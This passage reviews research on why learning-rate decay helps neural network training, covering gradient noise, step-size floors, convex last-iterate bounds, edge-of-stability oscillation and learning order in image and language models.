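Real language models show conflict of this kind. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. In each, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps. To find out why, they measured how much the loss on each token of held-out text changed between step t and step 2t. If Δℓ_i is the change for token i, their measure of cancellation is

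D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

If the loss on one token changes by −4 and the loss on another by +3, the changes sum to −1 and their absolute values sum to 7, so D = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. D is 0 if the loss on every token changes in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel exactly.

The size of the change in average loss equals M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes for individual tokens and D is the fraction of those changes that cancels out. During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it ten times slower, so most of the slowdown came from cancellation, which Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning. The gradients for different tokens also increasingly opposed each other.

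This resembles overlapping skills more than competition between independent ones. Under sign descent, independent skills compete for signs without conflicting, whereas here an update that helped some tokens harmed others. After the slowdown, D was lower in larger models, as expected if they have more room to keep skills apart.

The experiments provide little evidence about how the learning rate affects competition between skills. In the main runs, the rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. Larger models used lower peak rates, so the effect of the peak rate can't be separated from that of model size. Mircea and colleagues repeated the runs with cosine decay, which lowered the final loss by 0.02 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. But they didn't report D for these runs, and they suggest that decay helps through a mechanism that zero-sum learning doesn't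 account for.

Other results suggest that lowering the rate would not reduce the conflict directly. After the slowdown, the change in each token's loss was almost proportional to the step's length, so halving a step would halve both the increases and the decreases in loss, leaving D for that step unchanged. Raising the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens also had no visible effect on D, so gradient noise is probably not the main cause of the conflict.

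However, D was lower between checkpoints that were further apart, so some of the opposing changes must have been temporary. A lower learning rate might reduce those. Measuring D during a cooldown would not settle the question, because M(1 − D) has to rise whenever the loss falls faster, whatever the reason.

### How to tell competition from the noise floor

The Resource model predicts that cutting the learning rate from above η* to η* makes a half-learned skill improve faster per step, whereas the noise floor explanation predicts slower progress. The extra improvement should also remain if the rate goes back up.

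Learning rates have to be compared by progress per step. Whenever N₀ increases with η, even linearly, a lower rate gives more progress for the same intrinsic time. This makes training more efficient per unit of learning rate, but it doesn't make the loss fall in fewer steps.

The two explanations also predict different loss curves. The Resource model includes the updates that jitter wastes but leaves jitter out of the loss. In the model, cutting the learning rate can therefore make the loss curve steeper but can't cause a sudden drop, and learning stops as η approaches zero. Yet in the cooldown experiments of Dremov and colleagues, perplexity followed the shape of the learning-rate curve to the end of the cooldown. Competition could contribute to the early part of a cooldown, but it can't explain the end.

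The evidence from individual skills is mixed. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on cities and names, decay left the predictable names with a higher loss, the opposite of faster learning. Gottesman and colleagues found that a language model learned the largest share of new facts when its learning rate was lowest, but by then it had also trained the longest.

Weight averaging provides a better test because it removes jitter from the finished model without changing how the model trained. An averaged model from a constant-rate run therefore contains only what the network learned at the high rate. If a lower rate sped up the learning of new skills, decayed models should clearly beat averaged ones. On ordinary pretraining data, Tian and colleagues found that averaged models did about as well on benchmarks as decayed models, which suggests that the constant rate had not held back much learning.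 On their higher-quality data, the decayed model's loss was about 3% lower. Faster learning at the lower rate could explain part of that gap, but so could jitter that remained after averaging four or five checkpoints.

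## Would decay help if gradients had no noise?

The Resource model describes learning as a smooth flow, but real training moves the weights in jumps. Liu and colleagues' footnote on the subject doesn't explain why these jumps should make decay necessary. They do so only with certain optimizers and losses.

### Gradient flow and gradient descent

If the steps of gradient descent get ever smaller and more numerous, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow:

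dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient on all the data. The loss can't rise along this curve, and the learning rate η only sets how fast the weights travel along it. Gradient descent instead computes the gradient once per step and moves in a straight line, even if the gradient changes along the way.

On the one-weight loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a noise-free step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If η is below 1/λ, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, the weight overshoots but still lands closer. At any rate below 2/λ, every step multiplies the loss by the same factor, (1 − ηλ)², because the gradient is proportional to the weight's distance from the minimum. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, 100 steps from x = 1 bring the loss down to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the same run with gradient noise stalled at 0.026.

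Finite steps alone therefore create no floor on a quadratic loss, and decay has no special advantage there either. After T steps, x equals its starting value multiplied by all the factors 1 − η_tλ. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so a falling schedule ends at exactly the same point as that schedule run backwards. This holds for a quadratic loss with any number of weights.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls noise the real justification for schedules, based on a similar example. A constant rate converges on its bowl-shaped loss when there is no noise. With noise added, a constant rate leaves an average loss of 0.2142 over the last 50 steps, while cutting the rate in stages reduces it to 0.0025. But the example relies on steps that shrink with the gradient and on constant curvature, and large networks may have neither.

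### Steps that don't shrink

Sign descent の steps don't shrink while η is fixed, so with η = 0.1, a weight that starts at x = 0.25 goes to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. The loss stays at λη²/8, or 0.00125λ, which is called the step-size floor, even though every gradient is exact. Cutting η to 0.02 takes the weight from 0.05 to 0.01 in two steps, after which it alternates between −0.01 and 0.01 with a loss 25 times lower.

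The exact step-size floor depends on where the weight starts, but its average over starting points is λη²/6, where λ is the curvature. The noise floor of sign descent is about 0.31ση when the noise σ is strong. The step-size floor grows faster with η, and the two are about equal when λη ≈ 1.9σ, where a single step changes the gradient by about twice the noise. This boundary is rough because the noise formula assumes that noise dominates. Still, it suggests that large batches stop being a substitute for decay because they shrink σ but not the step-size floor.

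In *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) asked when a cooldown helps if the noise shrinks with the gradient. The noise shrinks this way when a model can fit every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum and every batch gives the same gradient.

Let the noise be s times as large as the gradient. For SGD on a single weight, the average of x² after one step, m′, is then

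m′ = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²λ²s²] m

This equation has no added term, unlike the one for constant noise, so with a constant learning rate m shrinks towards zero by the same factor at every step. The bracket is smallest at η = 1/(λ(1 + s²)). Since this η is best at every step, no schedule can beat a constant learning rate set to that value. With λ = 1 and s = 0.5, the best learning rate is 0.8, and each step cuts m to a fifth of its previous value. Singh and colleagues say that this half of their argument restates known results.

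Sign descent behaves differently under the same noise. Because noise and gradient shrink together, the chance p of getting the sign right is the same at any distance from the minimum. For s = 0.5 and Gaussian noise, it is 97.7% whether x is 1 or 0.01. The weight therefore takes steps of η towards the minimum with probability p and away from it with probability q = 1 − p. For p above ½, Singh and colleagues solved this random walk exactly. Averaged over starting points,

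average of x² = η² × [1/3 + q/(2p − 1) + q/(2p − 1)²]

When every sign is correct (p = 1), only the 1/3 in the bracket remains, so the noise-free floor is λη²/6. At p = 0.977 the bracket is 0.38, so noise raises the floor by only about 15%. Simulations agreed with the formula and also showed a floor proportional to η² for AdamW.

They then ran WSD schedules with cooldowns of different lengths, tuning the peak learning rate separately for each length. The table shows the final loss without a cooldown divided by the final loss with the best cooldown.

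| Loss and noise | SGD | Sign descent | Normalized SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, noise proportional to gradient | no gain | 1.7 million | 380,000 |
| Quadratic with an added x⁴ term, same noise | no gain | 1.5 million | not tested |
| Two-layer linear network, same noise | no gain | 5.8 million | not tested |
| Quadratic, with constant noise added | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On the first quadratic, a long cooldown made SGD's final loss about 20 times worse because it wasted steps. The factors in the millions are so large because only the step size kept the loss above zero. When the noise had a constant part, every method needed decay, and the gains were modest.

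Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The variance of the gradient noise scaled as the squared gradient to the power 0.56, where 0 would mean constant noise and 1 would mean noise proportional to the gradient. Under their theory, an exponent of 0.56 gives SGD a loss floor of order η^2.3, which is too small to notice in this experiment. SGD did best with no cooldown, and its training loss was 2.4 times as high when the cooldown took up 95% of the run. A cooldown did reduce sign descent's training loss, but only from 0.077 to 0.066.

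As with SGD, a long cooldown hurt Adam, making its loss 3.5 times as high. This goes against the simple view of Adam as sign descent. Adam's steps stay the same size only if the gradients do, and here the gradient shrank 500-fold during training, faster than Adam's running average of squared gradients could follow. Adam was then dividing by an outdated, larger average, so its updates shrank from 33% to 2% of the length of a full sign-descent step.

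In language models, gradients usually still differ between batches at the best possible weights, because the next token is often unpredictable even for a perfect model. Language models therefore belong in the last row of the table, where all the optimizers benefit from decay and it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from step size.

None of Singh and colleagues' models reproduces the cooldowns of roughly 20% to 35% that work well in practice. In their simulations, either no cooldown or a broad range of long ones did best. They suspect the mismatch comes from something their models leave out, such as the features a network learns during training.

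### Losses with kinks

Plain gradient descent has the same problem as sign descent if the loss has a kink. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 however close x is to zero, so gradient descent on |x| is sign descent. It ends up stepping back and forth across the kink with an average loss of η/2.

Optimization theorists have long studied convex losses that may have kinks. Their standard guarantees cover the average of all the weights visited, or the best of them, and the benefit of decay doesn't show up in either. It shows up in guarantees about the final weights. Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved such a guarantee for any schedule in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (2023). Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and G a limit on the typical size of a batch gradient. Let S_k be the sum of the learning rates from step k to the end, and Q_k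 the sum of their squares. After T steps,

excess loss ≤ D²/(2S₁) + G²Q₁/(2S₁) + (G²/2) × Σ η_k Q_k/(S_k S_{k+1})

where the sum runs over every step k except the last. The first term falls as the run accumulates intrinsic time. The second is a general cost of long steps. The third penalizes a large step taken when little learning rate remains to correct it, because S_{k+1} is then small.

At a constant rate, the third term grows with the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this growth. For 100,000 steps, with the peak rate tuned for each schedule, the bound comes to the following multiples of DG/√T:

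| Schedule | Bound |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.62 |
| WSD, last 20% decaying to zero | 2.16 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.06 |
| Linear to zero | 2.00 |

With a sharper proof, the bound for linear decay matches the best that any method can guarantee on such losses, with or without noise. Zamani and Glineur had already proved that linear decay is optimal for exact gradients, so decay helps on the worst losses of this type even without noise. Defazio and colleagues explain the result by noting that linear decay gives each gradient about the same weight as averaging would.

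Linear decay is also close to optimal on smoother losses. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the best possible schedule for noisy gradients of a smooth convex loss, with or without an added simple term that has kinks. Linear decay has the same leading error term as this schedule, which falls as 1/√T, and is worse only in a smaller term.

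*Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey, reports that in practice Defazio and colleagues found linear decay beat cosine and other common schedules across ten deep-learning problems, a series of language models and logistic regression. They could improve on it by measuring the gradient's size throughout one run, then using those measurements and the theory to derive new schedules. These schedules included a warmup and a final decay that nobody had put in by hand.

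*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots the bound at every step of a run and compares it with the loss of a 210-million-parameter language model. The curves have nearly the same shape, including the sudden drop when a WSD cooldown begins. A bound on the lowest loss reached so far does not have this shape. The theory also predicts that the best peak learning rate falls as 1/√T and is about twice as high for cosine as for WSD. Both predictions match earlier measurements.

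The drop appears in the bound only when Schaipp and colleagues assume that gradients stay the same size throughout training. It disappears when they let the gradients shrink as 1/√t or 1/t. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' account, in which decay matters when the steps would otherwise not shrink.

The bound also partly explains why short cooldowns work well. If the peak rate is tuned, the best cooldown lasts the whole run, which is linear decay, but if the peak is fixed, a shorter cooldown can be best because a long one would leave too little intrinsic time. Real training runs showed the same pattern. At low peak rates, a cooldown of intermediate length gave the lowest loss, while at high enough peak rates, longer cooldowns always helped.

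Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to set learning rates for models of 124 and 210 million parameters. When they extended a training run, using the rate calculated from the theory for the longer run gave a noticeably lower loss than keeping the old rate. They could also tune the peak rate for one schedule and calculate a good peak for another.

Surprisingly, a theory of convex losses works for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. This may be partly because the proof uses convexity only to compare points on the training path with each other and with a target, which can be a nearby local minimum. Belloni and colleagues found that steps against the gradient tend to bring a network closer to its final weights, which is roughly what the proof requires.

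Another reason is that the loss enters the bound only through D and G, so any run whose gradients stay about the same size should produce a similar curve. G includes gradient noise as well as the true slope, so we can't tell from the match whether noise or kinks keep the gradients large. Noise is the more likely cause in language models, and if so, the match is better evidence for the noise floor than for a separate effect of finite steps. Also, the theory describes SGD, but the experiments used AdamW.

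### When curvature meets the learning rate

Plain gradient descent can oscillate forever even when the loss is smooth and the gradients are exact. For example, suppose the loss for a single weight x is 10.5x² − 25x⁴ near its minimum at zero. The curvature is 21 at the minimum and lower further out. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the weight can't settle at zero because the curvature there exceeds the stability limit of 2/η = 20. At x = 0.1 the gradient is exactly 2, so the next step takes the weight to −0.1, where the gradient is −2 and the following step takes it back. The loss stays at about 0.10. Lowering η by 10%, to 0.09, raises the limit to 22.2, so the weight converges to zero and the excess loss disappears.

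Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, analyse losses of this form. For curvature S at the minimum and a fourth-power term −Qx⁴/4, the weight settles at

x² = (S − 2/η)/Q

if S is above 2/η, and at zero otherwise. The example has S = 21 and Q = 100.

This limit matters in practice because networks trained with exact gradients usually end up close to it, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found. Sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers around that value while the weights oscillate along the sharpest directions. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises.

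*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why the weights don't diverge. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S its gradient. The second term changes sign with x and causes the oscillation. The third term doesn't change sign, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and more strongly the larger the oscillation. When sharpness rises above 2/η, the oscillation grows until this term pushes sharpness back below the limit, and the oscillation then dies down again.

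Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average out the oscillation and describe only the path of its centre. When one direction is at the limit, this path, the central flow, is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². There is only one value of σ² that holds sharpness at exactly 2/η, so the theory can predict the size of the oscillation without tracking it. In small networks trained on images, the predictions closely matched the measured oscillations and losses. They were less accurate at very high rates and, in some cases, with the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

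The central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A higher learning rate therefore moves the weights faster but restricts them to a smaller region.

The oscillation also raises the loss above its value at the centre, by σ²/η for a single direction. Cohen and colleagues note that averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate would give a loss similar to the one at the centre. The same happens in the river valley, except that here the oscillation comes from overshooting instead of noise. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow for such a valley, with very steep sides and a gently sloping floor. If the floor's slope is proportional to a small number ε, the weights cross the valley at every step, sharpness fluctuates over about 1/√ε steps, and progress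 along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The derivation is not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the path stays within the stable region, and Berthier notes that losses can be constructed for which this fails.

### Cutting the rate at the edge of stability

Suppose that sharpness is at the limit of 2/η and the learning rate drops from η to η/2. Each step now multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by about 1 − (η/2)(2/η) = 0, so the oscillation and its contribution to the loss disappear almost at once. Even a 10% cut makes the factor −0.8, which reduces the oscillation's contribution to the loss by 99% within about ten steps.

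The cut also lets the weights enter sharper regions. At the sharpness limit, the weights can't follow the part of the gradient that would increase sharpness. Let r be the share of the squared gradient that remains after removing this part. The loss at the centre then falls by ηr‖∇L‖² per step before the cut and by ½η‖∇L‖² just after it, so halving the rate speeds up this fall only if r is below one half. Cohen and colleagues find that higher rates usually train faster with exact gradients, so the slowdown from smaller steps probably tends to matter more than the access to sharper regions.

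Sharpness can then rise to the new limit, where the oscillation starts again. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers tested this with exact gradients on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness began to rise as soon as they cut the learning rate, and it kept rising until it reached the new 2/η or training ended. This fits the rise in sharpness that Kalra and colleagues measured in language models during decay.

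As a cooldown brings the learning rate η to zero, the limit 2/η grows without bound, while sharpness rises more and more slowly because the weights barely move. The oscillation should therefore stop before the cooldown ends, leaving nothing for further decay to reduce. In language models, however, perplexity keeps falling until the end of the cooldown. Reduced oscillation at the edge of stability may explain part of the early drop, but the final drop needs another explanation, such as noise.

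Adam complicates this because its steps depend on the recent size of the gradient. Cohen and colleagues also studied a simplified version of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, with one step size for all weights. At the edge of stability, oscillation makes the gradients larger until the actual step size equals 2/S, whatever the nominal learning rate. The nominal rate then controls only how strongly the oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions. If the optimizer divides each gradient by its current length, σ² is about η²/4, which adds Sη²/8 to the loss, the same floor as in the first sign-descent example.

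In experiments with this optimizer, a higher nominal rate slowed progress at first because the push towards flatter regions worked against reducing the loss. Later it sped progress up because flatter regions allow longer steps. That later speedup would come too late to help a run that is about to end, so holding the rate high and cutting it near the end may make sense even without noise.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, adds the delay that the central flow leaves out. The model measures time in intrinsic time, and the size x of the oscillation follows

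dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so the learning rate enters only through the stability limit. Since x needs time to grow, sharpness overshoots the limit before the oscillation can bring it back. When the oscillation finally becomes large, the path turns sharply and the loss spikes. Marion found that following the centre of the oscillation in smaller steps removed these spikes in a small network, while sharpness still settled at the limit. The spikes are therefore an effect of finite steps, and full-batch training shows them without any gradient noise.

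### Experiments that remove the noise

Full-batch training is the cleanest way to separate the effects of finite steps from those of noise. In *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, Rosca (2023) found that lowering the learning rate at the edge of stability made training more stable. Rosca also designed a learning rate that adapts to the estimated gap between a gradient descent step and gradient flow. Tests on image classifiers, some with full batches, showed a trade-off between stability and performance.

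These experiments confirm that decay has an effect without noise, but they used image classifiers and didn't measure how much of a full cooldown's drop in loss remains when the noise is removed. For language models, the closest evidence is the gap of about 0.01 in loss that Meterez and colleagues found between Seesaw and cosine decay above the critical batch size. Seesaw also lowers the learning rate, though by less than cosine decay does, so this gap reflects only part of the contribution of shorter steps.

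## Does decay help by changing which patterns are learned?

Noise and overshooting affect how precisely a network settles. Another explanation is that a high early learning rate also affects what the network learns. It comes from work on image classifiers around 2019. Those networks trained on the same images dozens or hundreds of times, so they could memorize them, and researchers cared more about accuracy on new images than about training loss. Most language models see most of their data only once, so this explanation is mainly of historical interest, though parts of it may still apply.

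### Learning in the right order

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01, and divided both rates by five after 60, 120 and 150 passes through the training data. Until the first cut, the low-rate network did better on both training images and new ones. Then the high-rate network overtook it and finished with 90.4% accuracy on new images, against 84.9% for the low-rate network. A noise floor explains why the high-rate network was behind before the first cut, but not why it finished ahead.

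Their explanation is that the two networks learned patterns in a different order. They built an artificial dataset in which each example has two halves and a label of +1 or −1. The first half may contain a pattern P, a long list of random numbers that leans in one direction for +1 and in the opposite direction for −1. A straight boundary separates the labels, so P is easy to fit, but finding the right direction among so many random numbers takes many examples. The second half may contain a pattern Q, one of three nearly identical vectors. The middle one means +1 and the outer two mean −1, so no straight boundary can separate the labels, which makes Q hard to fit. But Q has so little randomness that a few examples are enough to learn it.

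Suppose 20% of examples contain only P, 20% contain only Q, and 60% contain both. At a low learning rate, the network memorizes Q very quickly. It can then classify the mixed examples from Q alone, so their gradients nearly vanish, and it learns P only from the 20% of examples that contain only P.

At a high learning rate, noise keeps switching the network's hidden units on and off. The network can't learn Q, because Q requires particular units to respond to particular vectors. Instead, it learns P from all the examples that contain P, which are 80% of the total. When the rate falls, the units settle and the network learns Q from the examples that contain only Q, without losing P.

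Li, Wei and Ma proved this for a very wide two-layer network with random noise added to every gradient. In their proof, examples with only P are scarcer than in the illustration above, numbering about half the dimensions in P. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the low-rate network would have to learn P from about 500 examples, and it gets a substantial share of the P-only test examples wrong. The high-rate network's error is about √(1,000/100,000), or a tenth, as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. The argument requires a non-convex loss, because on a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, the order of learning can't change where training ends.

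To test the idea on images, they added a 7 × 7-pixel patch that identified the class. The patch served as Q and the photograph as P. In the training set, 20% of the images were photographs without a patch, 64% were photographs with one, and 16% were patches alone. One network trained at a learning rate of 0.004 for 60 passes, while another trained at 0.1 for 30 passes and then at 0.004. The table gives their accuracy on new images without patches, as well as the accuracy of networks trained without patches.

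| Training data | Low rate throughout | High rate, then low |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, no patches | 65% | 76% |
| 50,000 images, most with patches | 70% | 88% |
| 50,000 images, no patches | 83% | 90% |

The low-rate network learned the patch early and did little better than if it had been trained on only the 10,000 clean images. The high-rate network didn't learn the patch until the rate fell, and it did nearly as well as if there had been no patches.

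Adding random noise inside the low-rate network for the first 30 passes raised its accuracy from 70% to 81%. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a similar treatment raised the low-rate network's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%, close to the high-rate network's. Early noise therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, even when the steps are short.

The patch test shows that the learning rate can change the order in which a network learns patterns, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs, which have no patch in the middle that gives the answer. However, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that high rates make image classifiers rely less on misleading shortcuts. They argue that hidden shortcuts in standard datasets help explain why high rates do well on them.

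The benefit may depend on how high the initial rate is. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) finds that initial rates slightly above the limit for convergence lead networks to learn a small set of useful features. Lower rates give a larger, less selective set, and much higher rates damage feature learning. A rival explanation doesn't involve the order in which patterns are learned. *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay* (Ren, Ma and Ying, 2024) shows in a simplified model that a long period at a high rate moves the network towards the smallest weights that fit the training data.

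### Simple and complex patterns

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) claims that a high early learning rate stops a network from memorizing noisy data, and that decay then lets it learn complex patterns.

They used entropy to measure complexity, meaning the variety of patterns within a category. Their artificial dataset has ten categories. In half of the data, each category has 10 equally common patterns, giving a complexity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In the other half, each category has 100 patterns, giving a complexity of about 6.6 bits.

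A convolutional network trained on this data learned the simple patterns quickly at the initial rate. When the rate fell, most of the gain in accuracy came from the complex patterns. Networks trained at lower constant rates learned more of the complex patterns, and the lowest rate did about as well as decay. Decay had a clear advantage only after the researchers made 10% of the data noisy. The network with a constant low rate then memorized more of the noisy examples and did worse on complex patterns than the network that had started at a high rate.

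Real photographs don't come sorted by complexity, so You et al. used them to test their theory indirectly. If networks learn more complex patterns later, what they learn later should be less useful on other datasets. They trained a network on ImageNet, cutting the learning rate twice, and fine-tuned a copy from each of the three stages on four other image collections. On Caltech256, a set of general objects, accuracy rose by 0.32 points for each point gained on ImageNet after the first cut, and by 0.22 after the second. This ratio fell on all four collections, though only from 0.25 to 0.24 on a set of bird photographs. The results support the theory only weakly, because any late improvement specific to ImageNet would produce them, whether or not it involved complex patterns.

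### The case against oscillation, and a reply

You et al. also argued against the standard view that decay works by stopping the weights from bouncing around a minimum. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, computed from all the training images at every step. Cutting the learning rate made almost no difference to training loss or test accuracy, no matter when they cut it.

This counts against the idea that decay prevents overshooting, but it fits the noise account, which predicts no benefit when gradients are exact. Kaichao You and colleagues also argue that sustained oscillation is hardly possible in modern networks. The largest curvature they measured was about 200, so they expect the weights to diverge at any rate above 2/200 = 0.01. The edge-of-stability experiments in the previous section contradict this.

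In their second experiment, which used ordinary batches, the network's best accuracy before a learning rate cut was clearly lower than its best accuracy afterwards. They reasoned that if noise only scatters the weights around a minimum, the network should sometimes land on the minimum by luck, so the two accuracies should be equal.

That reasoning works for one weight but not for many. In the earlier example with λ = σ = 1, if the scatter follows a normal distribution, a single weight's excess loss at η = 0.1 is below the average for η = 0.01 about a quarter of the time. With 100 such weights, the chance that their total excess loss is below the corresponding average is less than one in 10³⁰, and with millions of weights it is far smaller.

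Noise can also explain why complex patterns improved when the rate fell. The complex half of the artificial dataset has 1,000 patterns and the simple half has 100, so each complex pattern comes up a tenth as often. Noise therefore adds ten times as much loss on each complex pattern as on each simple one, by the formula from the section on forgetting. The network may have learned the complex patterns at the high rate, but too imprecisely to classify them correctly.

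Weight averaging gives some support to this reading. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) reports that an image classifier trained at a constant learning rate has a lower test loss when its weights from different points in the run are averaged. The network had therefore learned more at that rate than the test loss of its unaveraged weights indicated.

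The result with noisy data is harder to explain with the noise account. Both networks were training at a low rate by the end, so a difference in noise floors can't be why one did better on complex patterns. In this case, the early rate seems to have changed what the network learned.

### Starting low and waiting

Li, Lyu and Arora challenged the belief that good generalization requires a high initial rate. They studied networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output so that doubling the weights w has no effect on the loss. A step of SGD then turns the weights by an angle proportional to η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is their length. Noise makes the weights longer, and weight decay, with strength λ, makes them shorter. Writing G for ‖w‖²,

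change in G per step ≈ −2ηλG + η²s²/G

where s² is the total noise variance for weights of length 1. The two effects balance when

η/G = √(2ηλ)/s

In the long run, the size of each turn therefore depends only on the product ηλ, called the intrinsic learning rate. A tenfold cut in η makes the turns ten times smaller at first. But then the weights shrink, and the turns grow until they are only about 3.2 (√10) times smaller than before the cut. This explains why an image classifier's error often slowly rises again after a cut.

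The network approaches this balance over about 1/(ηλ) steps. Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that the network's predictions then no longer depend on its earlier learning rates. To test this, they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with different random schedules for 500 passes, then gave them all the same settings. The networks converged to the same accuracy, and all reached about 95% after a final learning rate cut.

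Another network was trained from the start at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual rate, which was cut only after 5,000 passes through the data. It matched the test accuracy of the usual schedule. In these experiments, a high early rate shortened training but did not improve test accuracy. Networks that had settled at a lower ηλ (the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient) before the final cut did better than those that had settled at a higher one.

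These results are compatible with Li, Wei and Ma's theorem, because the theorem covers a much shorter period. It applies to a network trained at a low rate and stopped once its training loss is low, well before 1/(ηλ) steps. The patch experiment lasted only 60 passes. Given thousands of passes, weight decay may erase what a network memorized too early. Few people would train that long to avoid a high rate, so the order of learning can still matter in practice.

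### Language models that see data once

Both versions of the explanation are weaker when each example appears only once. Memorizing a mislabelled image lowers the loss only if the image appears again. In Li, Wei and Ma's dataset, the low-rate network fails because it runs out of examples that contain only P. If it kept getting new ones, it would eventually learn P, though it would still learn little from the mixed examples. Learning in a better order could then reduce the amount of data needed, but it would affect the final result less.

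In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether early noise affects what a language model learns. They trained GPT-2 small at a constant learning rate and varied the noise by changing the batch size. When they repeated a set of about 100 million tokens, the noisier runs eventually reached a lower loss on new text, as also happens with image models. When the model saw each token once, less noise always gave a lower loss after the same number of steps.

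They then trained a model on batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps and switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model trained on large batches throughout. The two models' predictions differed about as much as those of two models trained only on large batches. The early noise had slowed learning without changing what the model learned. The experiment didn't vary the learning rate, which might affect learning in other ways, but Li, Wei and Ma's explanation depends on noise.

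Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, compared the best learning rates for the two kinds of training. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the best rate was close to the highest stable rate. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it was far below the highest stable rate. This held when Xiao changed the optimizer, removed weight decay or removed the schedule. Loss was similar on the training text and on new text, so a high rate had little memorization to prevent.

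Few tests from 2025 and 2026 bear on this explanation, and the ones below don't track which patterns a language model learns before and after decay in single-pass pretraining. They also disagree about whether high rates prevent memorization:

- Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned language models on student essays and medical cases containing private details. Models trained at higher rates memorized more of these details, even when the researchers compared models with the same training loss.
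- *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that a small GPT model learned a parity rule at moderate rates and then memorized its training data. At higher rates, it didn't learn the rule at all.
- *Taking a Big Step* (2025) finds that high rates do prevent full memorization in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. A high rate limits how irregular the learned function can be.

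The older explanation may become more relevant as developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training on a fixed collection of text many times, where too much repetition eventually raises the loss on new text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches work better with repeated data than in conventional pretraining, probably because their noise limits overfitting. A high early learning rate also adds noise, so it might help such models for the reasons Li, Wei and Ma gave for image classifiers.

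## How does the best learning rate change as training proceeds?

Noise, overshooting and competition between skills can each make a lower learning rate better at some point during training. When to start lowering it and how quickly to do so depend on how much the network still has to learn and how much noise each step adds.

### The best rate for a single step

Suppose we want to choose η so that the next step of SGD lowers the loss as much as possible on average. In this section, g is the gradient on all the data. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which holds the curvature in every direction. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient from a single example, so Σ/B describes the noise in a batch of B examples. Over a short step, the loss changes on average by

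−η|g|² + ½η²[gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B]

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. Inside the bracket, gᵀHg is the cost of overshooting, which occurs even with exact gradients. The trace tr(HΣ) is the total noise over all directions, with each direction's noise multiplied by its curvature. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best rate for this step:

η* = |g|² / [gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B]

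McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei derived this formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to work out how large a batch is worth using. On average, a step at twice η* leaves the loss unchanged, and a step at any higher rate raises it.

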